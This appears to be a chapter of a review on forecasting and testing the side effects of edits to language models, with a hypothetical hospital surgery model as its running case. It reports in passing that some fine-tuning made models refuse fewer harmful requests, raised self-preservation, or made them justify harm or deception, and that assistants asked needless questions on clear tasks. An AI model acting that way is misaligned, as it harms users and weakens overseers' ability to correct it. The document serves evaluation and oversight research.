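They also examined some odd failures. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar. Some models answered "Syria" when asked what language he spoke, and that answer had a much higher GradSim to the edited fact than the correct one did. When they edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, GradSim was close to zero and the edit mostly failed to carry over.

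*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, March 2026) presents a successor method that predicts unwanted changes better and takes fewer resources to run. It compares activations instead of gradients. The method runs each fact through the unedited model up to one middle layer, records the activation at the subject's last token, and takes the cosine between two facts' activations. It uses the last of the layers where tracing suggests the model stores facts. Hase and colleagues had found tracing little help in choosing where to edit, but here it picked a layer that performed within one percentage point of the best.

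They tested the measure on 1,000 pairs of facts, each with one edited fact and one that should have stayed the same, using five editing methods and three models. They then ranked the pairs twice, once by predicted change and once by measured change. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim on the same pairs.

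If predicted and actual changes have a correlation of 0.7 and both follow bell curves, engineers who test the tenth of behaviours with the highest predictions will find only about half of the tenth that actually change most. Baser and colleagues' figures may also overstate the method's accuracy. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of measured changes, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results.

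The measure predicts how much an answer will change, but not whether it will get better or worse, so it is best used to choose what to test. Baser and colleagues mapped 11,427 facts this way and found that, in the model GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 to 1,257 others. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects, so testing only facts about the edited person would miss most of the links. A hospital could similarly rank old patient records by their similarity to the cases the surgeon complained about, although nobody has shown that the method works for medical advice.

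### Predicting what a steering direction will do

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains why sparse autoencoders give misleading readings of steering directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Engineers could use one to see which features a steering direction contains before applying it. However, the autoencoder learned from ordinary activations, and a steering direction looks quite unlike them because it is the difference between two averages. For a direction linked to corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the five strongest features were nearly the same as when the autoencoder was given a list of zeros.

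Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured how steering changes the text a model writes. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they found a feature that responds to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering along it made the model write the digits of years. Steering along another feature, which responds to the word "say", strengthened a feature for "hello". Even a correct label for a feature can therefore be a poor guide to what steering along it will do.

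To predict such effects, they steered the model along 50,000 directions in turn. For each one they generated text, ran the text back through the model, and recorded how much each of 16,384 features had changed on average. They then fitted a linear formula,

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

where $x$ is the steering direction, $\hat{y}$ lists the predicted changes in all the features, and $M$ and $b$ come from the 50,000 trials. To steer towards a topic, they took the part of $M$ that belongs to its feature and subtracted a term for the changes that steering tends to cause in any direction.

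Chalnev and colleagues scored the steered text from 0 to 1 on how well it was both on topic and coherent. At its best strength, the new method averaged 0.36 over nine topics, compared with 0.22 for the usual method, which uses the difference between two averages, and 0.13 for pushing along the feature itself. On a larger model, the new method averaged 0.34 and the usual method 0.25, though the usual method did better on four of the nine topics.

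These scores measure how well the steering worked, not how accurately the formula predicted side effects, and another result suggests caution about those predictions. Engineers can also use the formula to solve for a direction that should change only the target feature, but steering with these directions scored an average of only 0.12. A formula can be accurate enough to find a useful direction but still too rough to rule out changes in thousands of other features.

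It also doesn't cover concepts without a feature of their own. The autoencoder for the larger model had no feature specific to London, so the researchers had to combine three broader ones. It doesn't cover strengths far from those in the trials either. Steering the small model towards London at a strength of 100 produced ordinary sentences about the city, but at 160 nearly all the output was about fashion shows and art exhibitions.

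### Predicting changes in character

Fine-tuning is harder to analyse than a single push because training, rather than a person, determines the changes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, each a direction for one character trait, such as flattery, to forecast fine-tuning's effect on those traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the usual way to find them, which is to apply the method for finding steering directions to the model's activations under opposing instructions. One such instruction might tell the model that it has no safety constraints.

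To predict how a set of training examples will change a model, engineers compare the answers in the examples with the model's own answers to the same prompts, measuring where each set lies along the direction for a trait such as flattery. If the examples lie further towards flattery, training on them should make the model more flattering. *Trait-space Monitoring* also describes a check during training, in which engineers measure the model's position along each direction at every saved checkpoint. This could reveal a shift early, but only after it has begun.

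The directions seem durable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions extracted early in a model's initial training still steered the finished model. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method could not extract directions for some traits, and that some pairs of traits interfered with each other when combined. A hospital would have to define a direction for each trait it cared about, and the forecast would miss any trait that nobody had listed.

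A forecast can also correlate highly with an edit's effects without being specific to that edit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a forecast, calculated from the slopes of the untrained model, that correlated at 0.785 to 0.800 with how far each test prompt's score moved during later training on insecure code. But the forecast for one training task predicted the effect of another nearly as well. Most of its success came from differences in how easily the prompts' scores move under any training.

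*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison of side-effect forecasts so far. Hunter, Terry and colleagues trained three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the effect on the other 23. A typical side effect was about a quarter the size of the effect on the target trait. The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

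| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Asking the model for the trait in an instruction, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning towards the same trait | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model | about 0.35 |
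| Training on examples of nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| How traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

Experiments predict an edit's side effects better than reasoning does. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the definitions and test questions for all the traits, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as predictions based on the effect of training on nothing in particular. At a correlation of 0.35, testing the tenth of behaviours predicted to change most would find about a quarter of those that actually do. An agent's confident account of an edit's side effects deserves no more trust than these forecasts unless the agent has run an experiment.

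The average effect of training on other traits predicts side effects surprisingly well because some changes happen whatever the training is for. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back towards its state before assistant training, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Hunter and colleagues also found side effects that few reviewers would guess. Training for cooperation made all three models comply more readily with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its drive for self-preservation. They conclude that developers should repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning.

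These results come from a single training run per combination, scored by another language model. They suggest an easy test for the surgery edit. Before any training, the hospital could instruct the model to give age less weight and measure what else changes in its advice.

### Predictions written down before the edit

A reviewer has to decide on a single edit to a single model, and a correlation across many edits isn't enough to make that decision. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (October 2026) came closer to the reviewer's position by recording a prediction of whether each edit would work before they evaluated the edited model.

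The researchers used small language models as assistants in a toy workspace with three items. When told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, most of the models usually asked which draft was meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. The researchers wanted to stop these needless questions but keep the necessary ones, so they paired each task with another that had the same wording but a different workspace, where the request was ambiguous. The surgery edit has the same structure, because age should count for less in some cases and still count in others. The experiment required models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when a request was clear, and only five of thirteen model families did both.

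Steering worked on all five models. Setting the activation's position along one direction, at one layer, turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. The effect grew faster than the strength of the push. On four of the models, moving the activation to where it normally sat when the model acted changed only 12% to 20% of decisions, while moving it about twice as far changed 72% to 97%. This is partly because a decision flips only when its score crosses a threshold, so a steady rise in the score can change behaviour suddenly. The effect also depended on the layer. On one Qwen model, the stronger push changed 97% of decisions at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and none at layer 20.

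Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the correction permanent by training two LoRA edits on the same corrections, one confined to layers near where steering had worked and the other spread over all layers. To pass, an edit had to halve both the number of times an automated supervisor stepped in and the total burden of supervision. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 needed questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

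The localised edit passed on Qwen but failed on Gemma, where the model stopped asking questions. The two models differed in one measurement, the overlap between the direction for asking and a direction for the style of the reply. The cosine between these directions was about 0.5 on Gemma and close to 0 on Qwen. The researchers wrote down the rule that a localised edit works where this overlap is small, then tested it on new models.

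| Model | Overlap with style | Depth of the steering site | Prediction for the localised edit | Localised edit | Edit to all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 78% | None: used to form the rule | Passed 3 runs of 3 | Failed all 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 81% | None: used to form the rule | Failed its 1 run | Passed its 1 run |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.07 | 53% | Pass | Failed all 3 | Passed all 3 |
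| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.42 | 55% | Fail | Failed all 3 | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 0.21 to 0.52 | 55% to 85% | The two rules disagreed | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed all 3 |

OLMo-3 had the smallest overlap, so the rule predicted that the localised edit would pass and the edit to all layers would fail. Instead, the localised edit failed and the edit to all layers passed. The researchers noticed that the steering site was nearer the middle of this network, and suggested that the later layers might undo the edit. They added a second rule based on depth. Both rules correctly predicted failure on Mistral-Nemo, so that result did not help to choose between them.

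Phi-4 was the deciding case because the overlap rule predicted that the localised edit would pass every test, while the depth rule predicted that it would lose too many needed questions. Both rules were wrong. In the first run, the edit lost only 9 needed questions, which was within the limit, but it cut the cost of supervision by 28%, short of the 50% target. The researchers had committed to stopping if their rules failed, and they did not invent a third to fit the same five models. Two repeats on Phi-4 then gave cuts of 49.5% and 72%, so whether the edit met the target depended on the run as well as the model.

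The number of layers an edit can change may partly explain why the edits only sometimes worked. On Gemma, which has 26 layers, an edit limited to three couldn't learn the corrections. With eight to twelve, it learned the crude rule "never ask". It needed 18 to learn to ask when the request was ambiguous. A narrow edit may therefore have room for a correction but not for its exceptions. In the surgery case, it might learn to ignore age completely, and tests on healthy old patients alone would not reveal this. But on Qwen, eight of 36 layers were enough, and nobody knows why the models differ.

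The evidence is limited because the tasks were tiny, the largest model had 14 billion weights, and Zavattari and colleagues recorded their predictions in their own notes, with no outside witness. They did report that two of their rules failed, which makes it less likely that they adjusted their predictions afterwards. They had unusually good access to their models' internals, but neither measurement they tried predicted which edits would work.

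### What to calculate and what to try out

Before anyone edits the surgery model, engineers could run thousands of old patient records through it and calculate how strongly the proposed change would act on each one. The surgeon would get a list of the patients most exposed to the edit, including groups that nobody had thought to mention. If young people with heart failure receive 60% of a change meant for healthy 78-year-olds, the surgeon can send the edit back at once. Engineers can also calculate how sensitive the result is to the chosen strength and compare dozens of candidate edits with little computation.

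A small share or a shallow slope is a weak basis for approving an edit, because it covers only the behaviours on the engineers' list and only the stage of the network where they calculated it. Someone has to make the edit on a test copy of the model to find out whether it still lowers the dose for a frail patient, whether it has learned the exceptions, and whether a second training run gives the same result.

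Calculating an edit's side effects and testing it in a trial work best together if the proposer commits to numbers before the trial. It might predict that the model will recommend surgery for 70% of healthy 78-year-olds, up from 40%, and that advice on drug doses will change in fewer than one case in a hundred. If the model recommends surgery for 95% of them in the trial, the surgeon reviewing the edit should hold it back even if every recommendation looks sensible, because the proposer has misunderstood what the edit does.

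## Testing an edited copy for side effects

Engineers can apply an edit to a *trial copy*, a duplicate of the model that no patient depends on, and compare its answers with the original's. Most of the side effects that a proposer "predicts" are therefore measured on a sample of cases, and the measurements are only as good as the sample. It makes sense to start by testing the behaviour that the edit should change, then test increasingly unrelated behaviour that should stay the same.

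### The target behaviour and its neighbours

The proposer should first test the edit on cases that weren't used to make it. For the surgery edit, these would be healthy old patients from other records, preferably from another hospital, and some old patients for whom age is a good reason not to operate.

The cases should test the advice itself, because a model can learn the right answer to a question without acting on it. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) turned the results of cancer trials into short facts, such as one drug combination being inferior to another for colon cancer. They gave five models 283 recent facts using 12 methods, including weight edits, further training and document search. Most methods taught the models to answer the original questions and rewordings of them. The gains were limited when a question named the two treatments in reverse order, and no method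 meaningfully improved open-ended reasoning or treatment recommendations. The edited surgery model might likewise agree that age alone is no reason to refuse an operation but still refuse operations to healthy 78-year-olds.

The next cases to test are close neighbours, which resemble the target but should get the same advice as before the edit. For the surgery edit, they include healthy 50-year-olds, very ill old people, and old people who need a drug dose instead of an operation.

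Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gave early evidence that an edit's effects on related topics are hard to predict. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet along 29 features related to social bias and politics. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" across the range of strengths that left the model usable raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. Some side effects were welcome, such as a 17% drop in age bias from a feature for "multiple perspectives". The tests were all multiple-choice and covered 29 features out of millions.

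Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, have since measured such effects on a much larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours, such as taking the initiative or admitting uncertainty, and tested three models. They found directions that reliably steered 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. They steered the models along each direction at five strengths, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of a steered behaviour and another behaviour showed an effect too consistent to be chance, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction.

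Much of this came from a single pattern, in which steering made the model either more expansive or more terse. But the effects also varied a lot between steering directions. On the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine. The effect between two behaviours often depended on which one the researchers steered. Pushing that model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but pushing it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. If a proposer reports no side effects for a steering edit, the most likely explanation is that they tested only a few behaviours.

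### Connected facts

Some edits should also change related facts. For example, changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship should also change the language he speaks. Cohen and colleagues (2023) built a set of tests for this, called RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), RippleEdits tests each edit with questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should stay the same.

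Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, gave the best results. Their RippleEdits benchmark covers single edits and connections of at most two steps, and omits rewordings of the edited fact because older tests already cover them.

The surgery edit has ripple effects too, but they are matters of judgement that no database lists. If the model starts recommending operations for healthy 78-year-olds, it should also start recommending the heart checks and anaesthetic assessments that come before surgery. A model that recommends the operation but still plans for palliative care has only partly learned the correction. The surgeon should list these connections before seeing any results.

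### General ability

An edit can also make a model worse overall. According to *KLOD* (2026), Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that editing could harm general abilities such as reasoning and answering questions, and other work from that year found that the damage grew with the number of edits. Newer methods meant to fix this have had mixed results.

In *MetaKE* (2026), researchers made 3,000 edits to a Llama 3 model in batches of 100. With three older methods, including MEMIT, scores on several general tasks fell to nearly zero. Scores were considerably more stable with AlphaEdit, which is designed to restrict each edit to changes that leave stored knowledge alone. But in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), Anand used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question,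 fell from 63% to 28%, about what guessing would achieve. Anand estimated the knowledge to protect from a smaller sample than usual, which may have contributed to the drop. Still, three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried ended at chance. The model passed every test of the edited facts throughout, and tests of neighbouring facts looked normal, so a reviewer who saw only those results would have approved the damaged model.

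Repeated edits can leave a model's general abilities mostly intact. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports a method that retained over 96% of a model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The method changes only entries for short word sequences in a separate memory, and penalises large changes to entries that the model uses often.

A model can also lose an ability that a benchmark does not measure while its score on that benchmark stays steady. In one of Anand's runs, a gentle form of LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places after 1,000 edits. Anand then gave the model documents to consult for each question, including a correct one, an outdated one and a misleading one. Its accuracy on unedited facts fell from 59% before the edits to 47%, because it had become worse at judging which document to believe. Ordinary document searches would rarely return so much conflicting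 information. But a surgery model that consults clinical guidelines needs to prefer the current version to a withdrawn one, and few hospitals would think to test that after an edit about age.

Steering can reduce general ability too, and the damage depends on the direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that largely preserved the abilities of a 70-billion-weight Llama model when steering it towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering it towards honesty. Neutral text fell on the "dishonest" side of the method's dividing line, so the method kept correcting answers that needed no correction.

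*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 23 methods on two Google models and measures side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. No steering method had a stronger target effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. The side effects tended to grow on unfamiliar inputs. One common method, which adds the difference between two averages, had nearly the same target effect in English as in four other languages. But the drop in how well answers addressed the question was 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, on a two-point scale. A hospital that tested its edit only on English notes could underestimate the harm to patients whose notes are in Spanish.

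### Substitutes for age

The last test on the list checks whether other signs of age, such as a date of birth or the word "retired", still trigger the old behaviour. Engineers can run it by taking one healthy patient's record and changing only how it conveys age. The percentages below are invented.

| How the record conveys age | Recommends surgery before the edit | Recommends surgery after the edit |
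|---|---|---|
| "78-year-old woman" | 40% | 70% |
| Date of birth only | 42% | 47% |
| "Retired teacher, lives with her great-grandson" | 45% | 46% |
| "50-year-old woman", otherwise identical | 82% | 82% |

The second and third rows show that the edit mostly changed how the model reacts to one way of writing an age. Hospital records nearly always contain a date of birth, so the edit might do little in practice, even though the first row alone would suggest it succeeded.

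Researchers have chosen tests so simple that this mistake is too easy to miss. Earlier work reported removing gender bias from a classifier that reads biographies by switching off gender-related features. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too simple to prove much, because switching off features for particular words could be enough to pass.

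A model can also infer information that an edit removed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models which no longer recall a fact directly can often recover it by reasoning from related facts. A surgery model that reads "qualified as a nurse in 1969" could estimate the patient's age from that, so the substitute tests should include similar records.

### Finding side effects that nobody listed

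Every test so far requires someone to think of what to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that searches for differences between the original and edited models without a list of what to look for.

The procedure starts with a large bank of prompts, grouped by subject. Both models answer the same prompts under the same settings, so any consistent difference comes from the edit. The researchers then split each group of prompts in half, give a strong language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first half, and ask it to describe how the two models differ. For the surgery model, one hypothesis might be that the edited version gives shorter answers about medication and seldom mentions kidney function.

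The second half of the prompts tests the hypothesis. Another language model reads the hypothesis and a single new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. If the hypothesis describes a real difference, the original's answers should score higher. The AUC is the chance that a random answer from the original scores higher than a random answer from the edited model. An AUC of 0.5 means the description is useless for telling the two models apart, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

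With many hypotheses, some will pass by luck. If 135 hypotheses were all false and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg method. They calculate for each hypothesis a p-value, the chance of a result at least that good if there were no real difference, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They then find the last hypothesis in the list that satisfies

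$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

and accept it along with all those before it. Here $i$ is the position in the list, $M$ is the number of hypotheses and $q$ is 0.05. With 135 hypotheses, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0004, but the 41st only has to be below 0.015. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to about 5%.

Finally, a language model groups the accepted hypotheses into themes for a person to read. Proposing and testing each hypothesis cost about nine cents, so 200 would cost about $18, plus the cost of running the two models.

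Pope and colleagues tested the procedure by planting known differences. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist, a narcissist or someone who wanted power, and compared it with an uninstructed copy. They tried 36 such personas four times each. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the planted persona, even though the prompts that produced it were about something else. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona, but the share ranged from 88% for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model was probably reluctant to express. These results are encouraging, but a faulty edit could be harder to detect because it may change very few answers, while an instruction to play a character changes nearly all of them.

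They then ran the procedure on three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions that invite common errors (15 groups) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
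| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37 | 13 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58 to 0.59 |

The ROME result matters most for reviewers because the usual tests missed the side effects. Ten edits changed minor facts, such as the year someone died, in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Accuracy on the edited facts and on rewordings of them rose from 36% to 98%, and the model's score on a standard yes-or-no test of its values hardly changed. Yet the edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had given Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where a man died. The edited model also tended to turn conversations into questionnaires and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

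The last of these findings needs a further test before anyone relies on it. An accepted hypothesis often combines several differences, and the blind test shows only that the combination helps to identify the model. A hypothesis that mentions both Albania and ethics could pass because of Albania alone. Pope and colleagues did not test the themes separately, but suggest doing so in future.

Unlearning Harry Potter had milder effects. The personality prompts turned up no side effects, but when the model completed sentences about real people and things, it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. A hospital that used only the personality prompts would have missed these problems.

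The choice of prompts is the procedure's main limit. A bank of personality statements would tell a surgeon little about drug doses, so a hospital would need to build one from its own clinical questions. The answers in these experiments were also short, at 112 tokens, and came from single questions, so faults that develop over a long consultation would not appear. Small differences can escape the statistics as well. With $N$ blind judgements per hypothesis, the lowest AUC that can pass is roughly

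$$0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $z$ is about 3.4 for the strictest threshold with 135 hypotheses. With the 200 judgements that Pope and colleagues used for ROME, this comes to 0.64, although the threshold loosens when many hypotheses pass. A fault that changes one answer in a thousand would leave the AUC almost exactly at 0.5, and the procedure would miss it.

### How many prompts are enough

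Suppose an edit causes a dangerous answer on a fraction $p$ of prompts. The chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a fault on 1 prompt in 1,000, 500 prompts will miss it with probability $0.999^{500}$, which is 61%. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, engineers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

prompts. As a rule of thumb, they need three divided by the fault's frequency. The same arithmetic shows how little a clean result proves. If 3,000 random cases reveal no fault, its frequency could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or ten of the hospital's 10,000 patients a year.

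If whoever checks the answers notices only half of the dangerous ones, engineers need about 6,000 prompts for the same 95% chance of catching one. Faults that the original model already had are even harder to test for, because engineers have to find out whether they have become more common. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unnecessary scans from 2% to 3% of patients, engineers would need about 3,800 patients for each version of the model. Testing both versions on the same patients usually lowers that number.

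Choosing test cases well helps far more than adding random ones. Suppose the edit harms one in ten young patients with heart failure, who make up 1% of the records. That is 1 patient in 1,000 overall, so a random sample needs about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of including at least one harmed patient. If calculations done before the edit identified this group as at risk, engineers can test it directly and need only 29 of these patients for the same chance. A reviewer should therefore ask how the proposer chose the test cases as well as how many there were. The best test set has targeted cases for the risks that someone can name and random ones for the rest.

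### Faults that the answers do not show

An edited model can give the right answers while keeping the knowledge or habit that the edit was supposed to remove. The clearest evidence comes from *unlearning*, the practice of trying to make a model forget something, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. Several papers from November 2026 found that popular unlearning methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it.

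In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried to make models forget certain people, then asked about them without using their names. The model had to recognise a person from one fact and pick out another fact about them. After each of three unlearning methods, Qwen3-8B still correctly answered 58% to 69% of these questions, all of which it had answered correctly before. For well-known people, its written reasoning often named the person it was supposed to have forgotten. However, two of the methods had barely lowered its score on direct questions either, so only the third, NPO, shows a clear contrast between direct and indirect questions. A Llama model forgot more, but its answers on other subjects got much worse.

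Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked which tests can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of fictional people and made comparison models in which the knowledge was certain to be either hidden or missing. An "ignorant" model had never learned about 48 of these people. A "hiding" model had learned about them and then unlearned them with its lower layers frozen, so the facts had to still be inside. Direct and reworded questions barely distinguished the two, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Tests of the models' internals did better, at 0.65 to 1.00. One used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the birthplace from the activations. Another measured relearning by retraining the model on half of the forgotten people and checking whether it also recalled the other half.

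Kaleem then applied these tests to NPO and another common method, RMU. The probes indicated that the facts were gone. But the edited models relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never known them learned them, so the edited models had retained something that made relearning easier. A reviewer who saw only the probe results would have wrongly concluded that the methods had completely removed the facts, even though the probes had passed their test on the hiding models.

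One of Kaleem's tests needs only the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. There is no reason for a model that never learned where someone was born to rank the true city below the others. The version of GPT-2 that never learned the facts typically gave the true city a probability of about 1 in 8,000, while versions that had unlearned them gave it less than 1 in a trillion. The test flagged every unlearned model, but it requires a matching model that never learned the facts. Kaleem could make one only because the models had less than a billion weights. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) recommends retraining several such models and comparing every layer of the edited model with their range of results, because even a model that has never seen the data will not score zero on a probe.

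Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a test that doesn't require retraining. They measured whether a model's activations for questions about a concept cluster, as they tend to when the model knows the concept, or scatter. They found that methods with nearly the same output scores could leave quite different activations. But how this clustering related to the recovery of knowledge depended on the recovery technique, so the measure is not yet a basis for passing or failing an edit.

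Not everyone would call this hiding. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts NPO and RMU as erasing knowledge because no prompt or trigger brings it back, while accepting that light retraining can restore some of it. The disagreement is partly about what "erase" means. Knowledge that no prompt can reach may be harmless if the model's weights will never change again, but a hospital that retrains its model every few months needs the knowledge to stay gone after retraining too.

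Test results can also depend on the form of the question. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut a model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91% but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same hazards only from 49% to 48%. The surgery model could similarly pass a test of its stated reasons if the edit only stops it from mentioning age. It might keep advising against operations and give "frailty" as the reason, so engineers should compare its recommendations as well as its stated reasons.

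### After release

Testing should continue after the edit leaves the trial copy. A hospital can first run the edited model silently beside the old one, showing surgeons only the old model's advice while engineers compare the two. At 10,000 patients a year, this covers 3,000 patients in about 110 days. If the hospital gave the edited model's advice to 5% of patients, it would take a year to reach 500, and a fault affecting 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of going unseen. A limited release is still useful after the silent run, because only real use shows how surgeons respond to the new advice. Before either stage, the hospital should decide which results would make it withdraw the edit.

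Routine updates can undo an edit. Steering built into the weights sometimes wears off after further training. Kaleem's relearning tests suggest that removed knowledge can return too, since retraining the models on some of the forgotten people helped them recall others. Suppose the hospital retrains its model on last year's surgical decisions by surgeons who were reluctant to operate on old people. The model could again put too much weight on age, even if none of those decisions involved the operations that led to the edit. Engineers should therefore repeat the original tests, including the substitute tests, after every update.

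Edits can also interact. AlphaEdit has to estimate which knowledge to protect from a limited sample, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting leaks accumulate with successive edits. When Anand made the same 1,000 edits to a Mistral model in three different orders, the damage to its judgement of documents varied more than threefold. Anand also found that the changes MEMIT had made to five layers of Qwen did almost no harm when applied one at a time but a great deal when applied together. Testing the parts of that edit separately would have missed the harm.

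Several small edits can add up to a large change even if each one is within the limit. Suppose the hospital rejects any edit that changes more than 1% of the model's advice on drug doses. If 40 edits each change 0.5%, always for different patients, every edit passes and a fifth of the advice changes. Reviewers would catch this by comparing each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

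Undoing an old edit is difficult when later edits depend on it. Suppose engineers correct the weight on age in March with a change $\Delta_A$ to a table of weights $W$, and in June add a correction about frailty, $\Delta_B$. They calculate the June edit on the model as it then stands, so that patients with the key $k_B$ get the intended output $v_B$:

$$(W + \Delta_A + \Delta_B)\,k_B = v_B$$

In September they discover a fault in the March edit and subtract it. The output for those patients becomes

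$$(W + \Delta_B)\,k_B = v_B - \Delta_A k_B$$

The June correction is now off by exactly the amount the March edit had contributed for frail patients. If the two groups of patients have nothing in common, that amount may be close to zero. But many frail patients are old, so removing one correction would probably make the other inaccurate.

If engineers instead restore the weights saved before March, they have to recalculate the June edit. The resulting model is untested, so it has to go through the whole sequence of tests like any new proposal. Engineers can rebuild the model this way only if the hospital has kept the old weights, the order of the edits, and the data and test cases behind each one. If the March fault is dangerous, the hospital should restore the old weights at once and do without the frailty correction until the new version has passed.

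## What a review screen should show

Testing an edit can produce thousands of answers and dozens of measurements, but the reviewer sees only what someone puts on a screen. The closest thing to a working example is GAM Changer, a tool for editing a much simpler kind of model. Wang, Kale and colleagues built it with doctors, who used it to find and correct faults in models that predict medical risk (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022).

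### GAM Changer

The tool edits generalized additive models (GAMs), which calculate a risk by adding up separate contributions from the facts about a patient:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $c$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve the model learned from data for one fact, $x_j$. One curve might give the contribution of age and another that of body temperature.

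The main part of the screen, the canvas, shows one curve at a time. The user selects a stretch of the curve and can drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or make it rise steadily with as little change as possible. The old curve stays visible in another colour. In the *GAM Changer* prototype (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), the canvas also had a shaded band for the model's uncertainty and bars for the number of patients at each point, so a doctor could see when a strange bump came from a handful of people.

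A performance panel updates after every change. It can measure accuracy for all patients, for the patients in the selected range, or for a chosen group such as women. Another panel compares the affected patients with everyone else on all the other features and lists the biggest differences first. The history panel saves a snapshot after each edit, with the time and a note on the reason, and the user can go back to any snapshot. Before saving the final model, the user must examine and confirm every edit.

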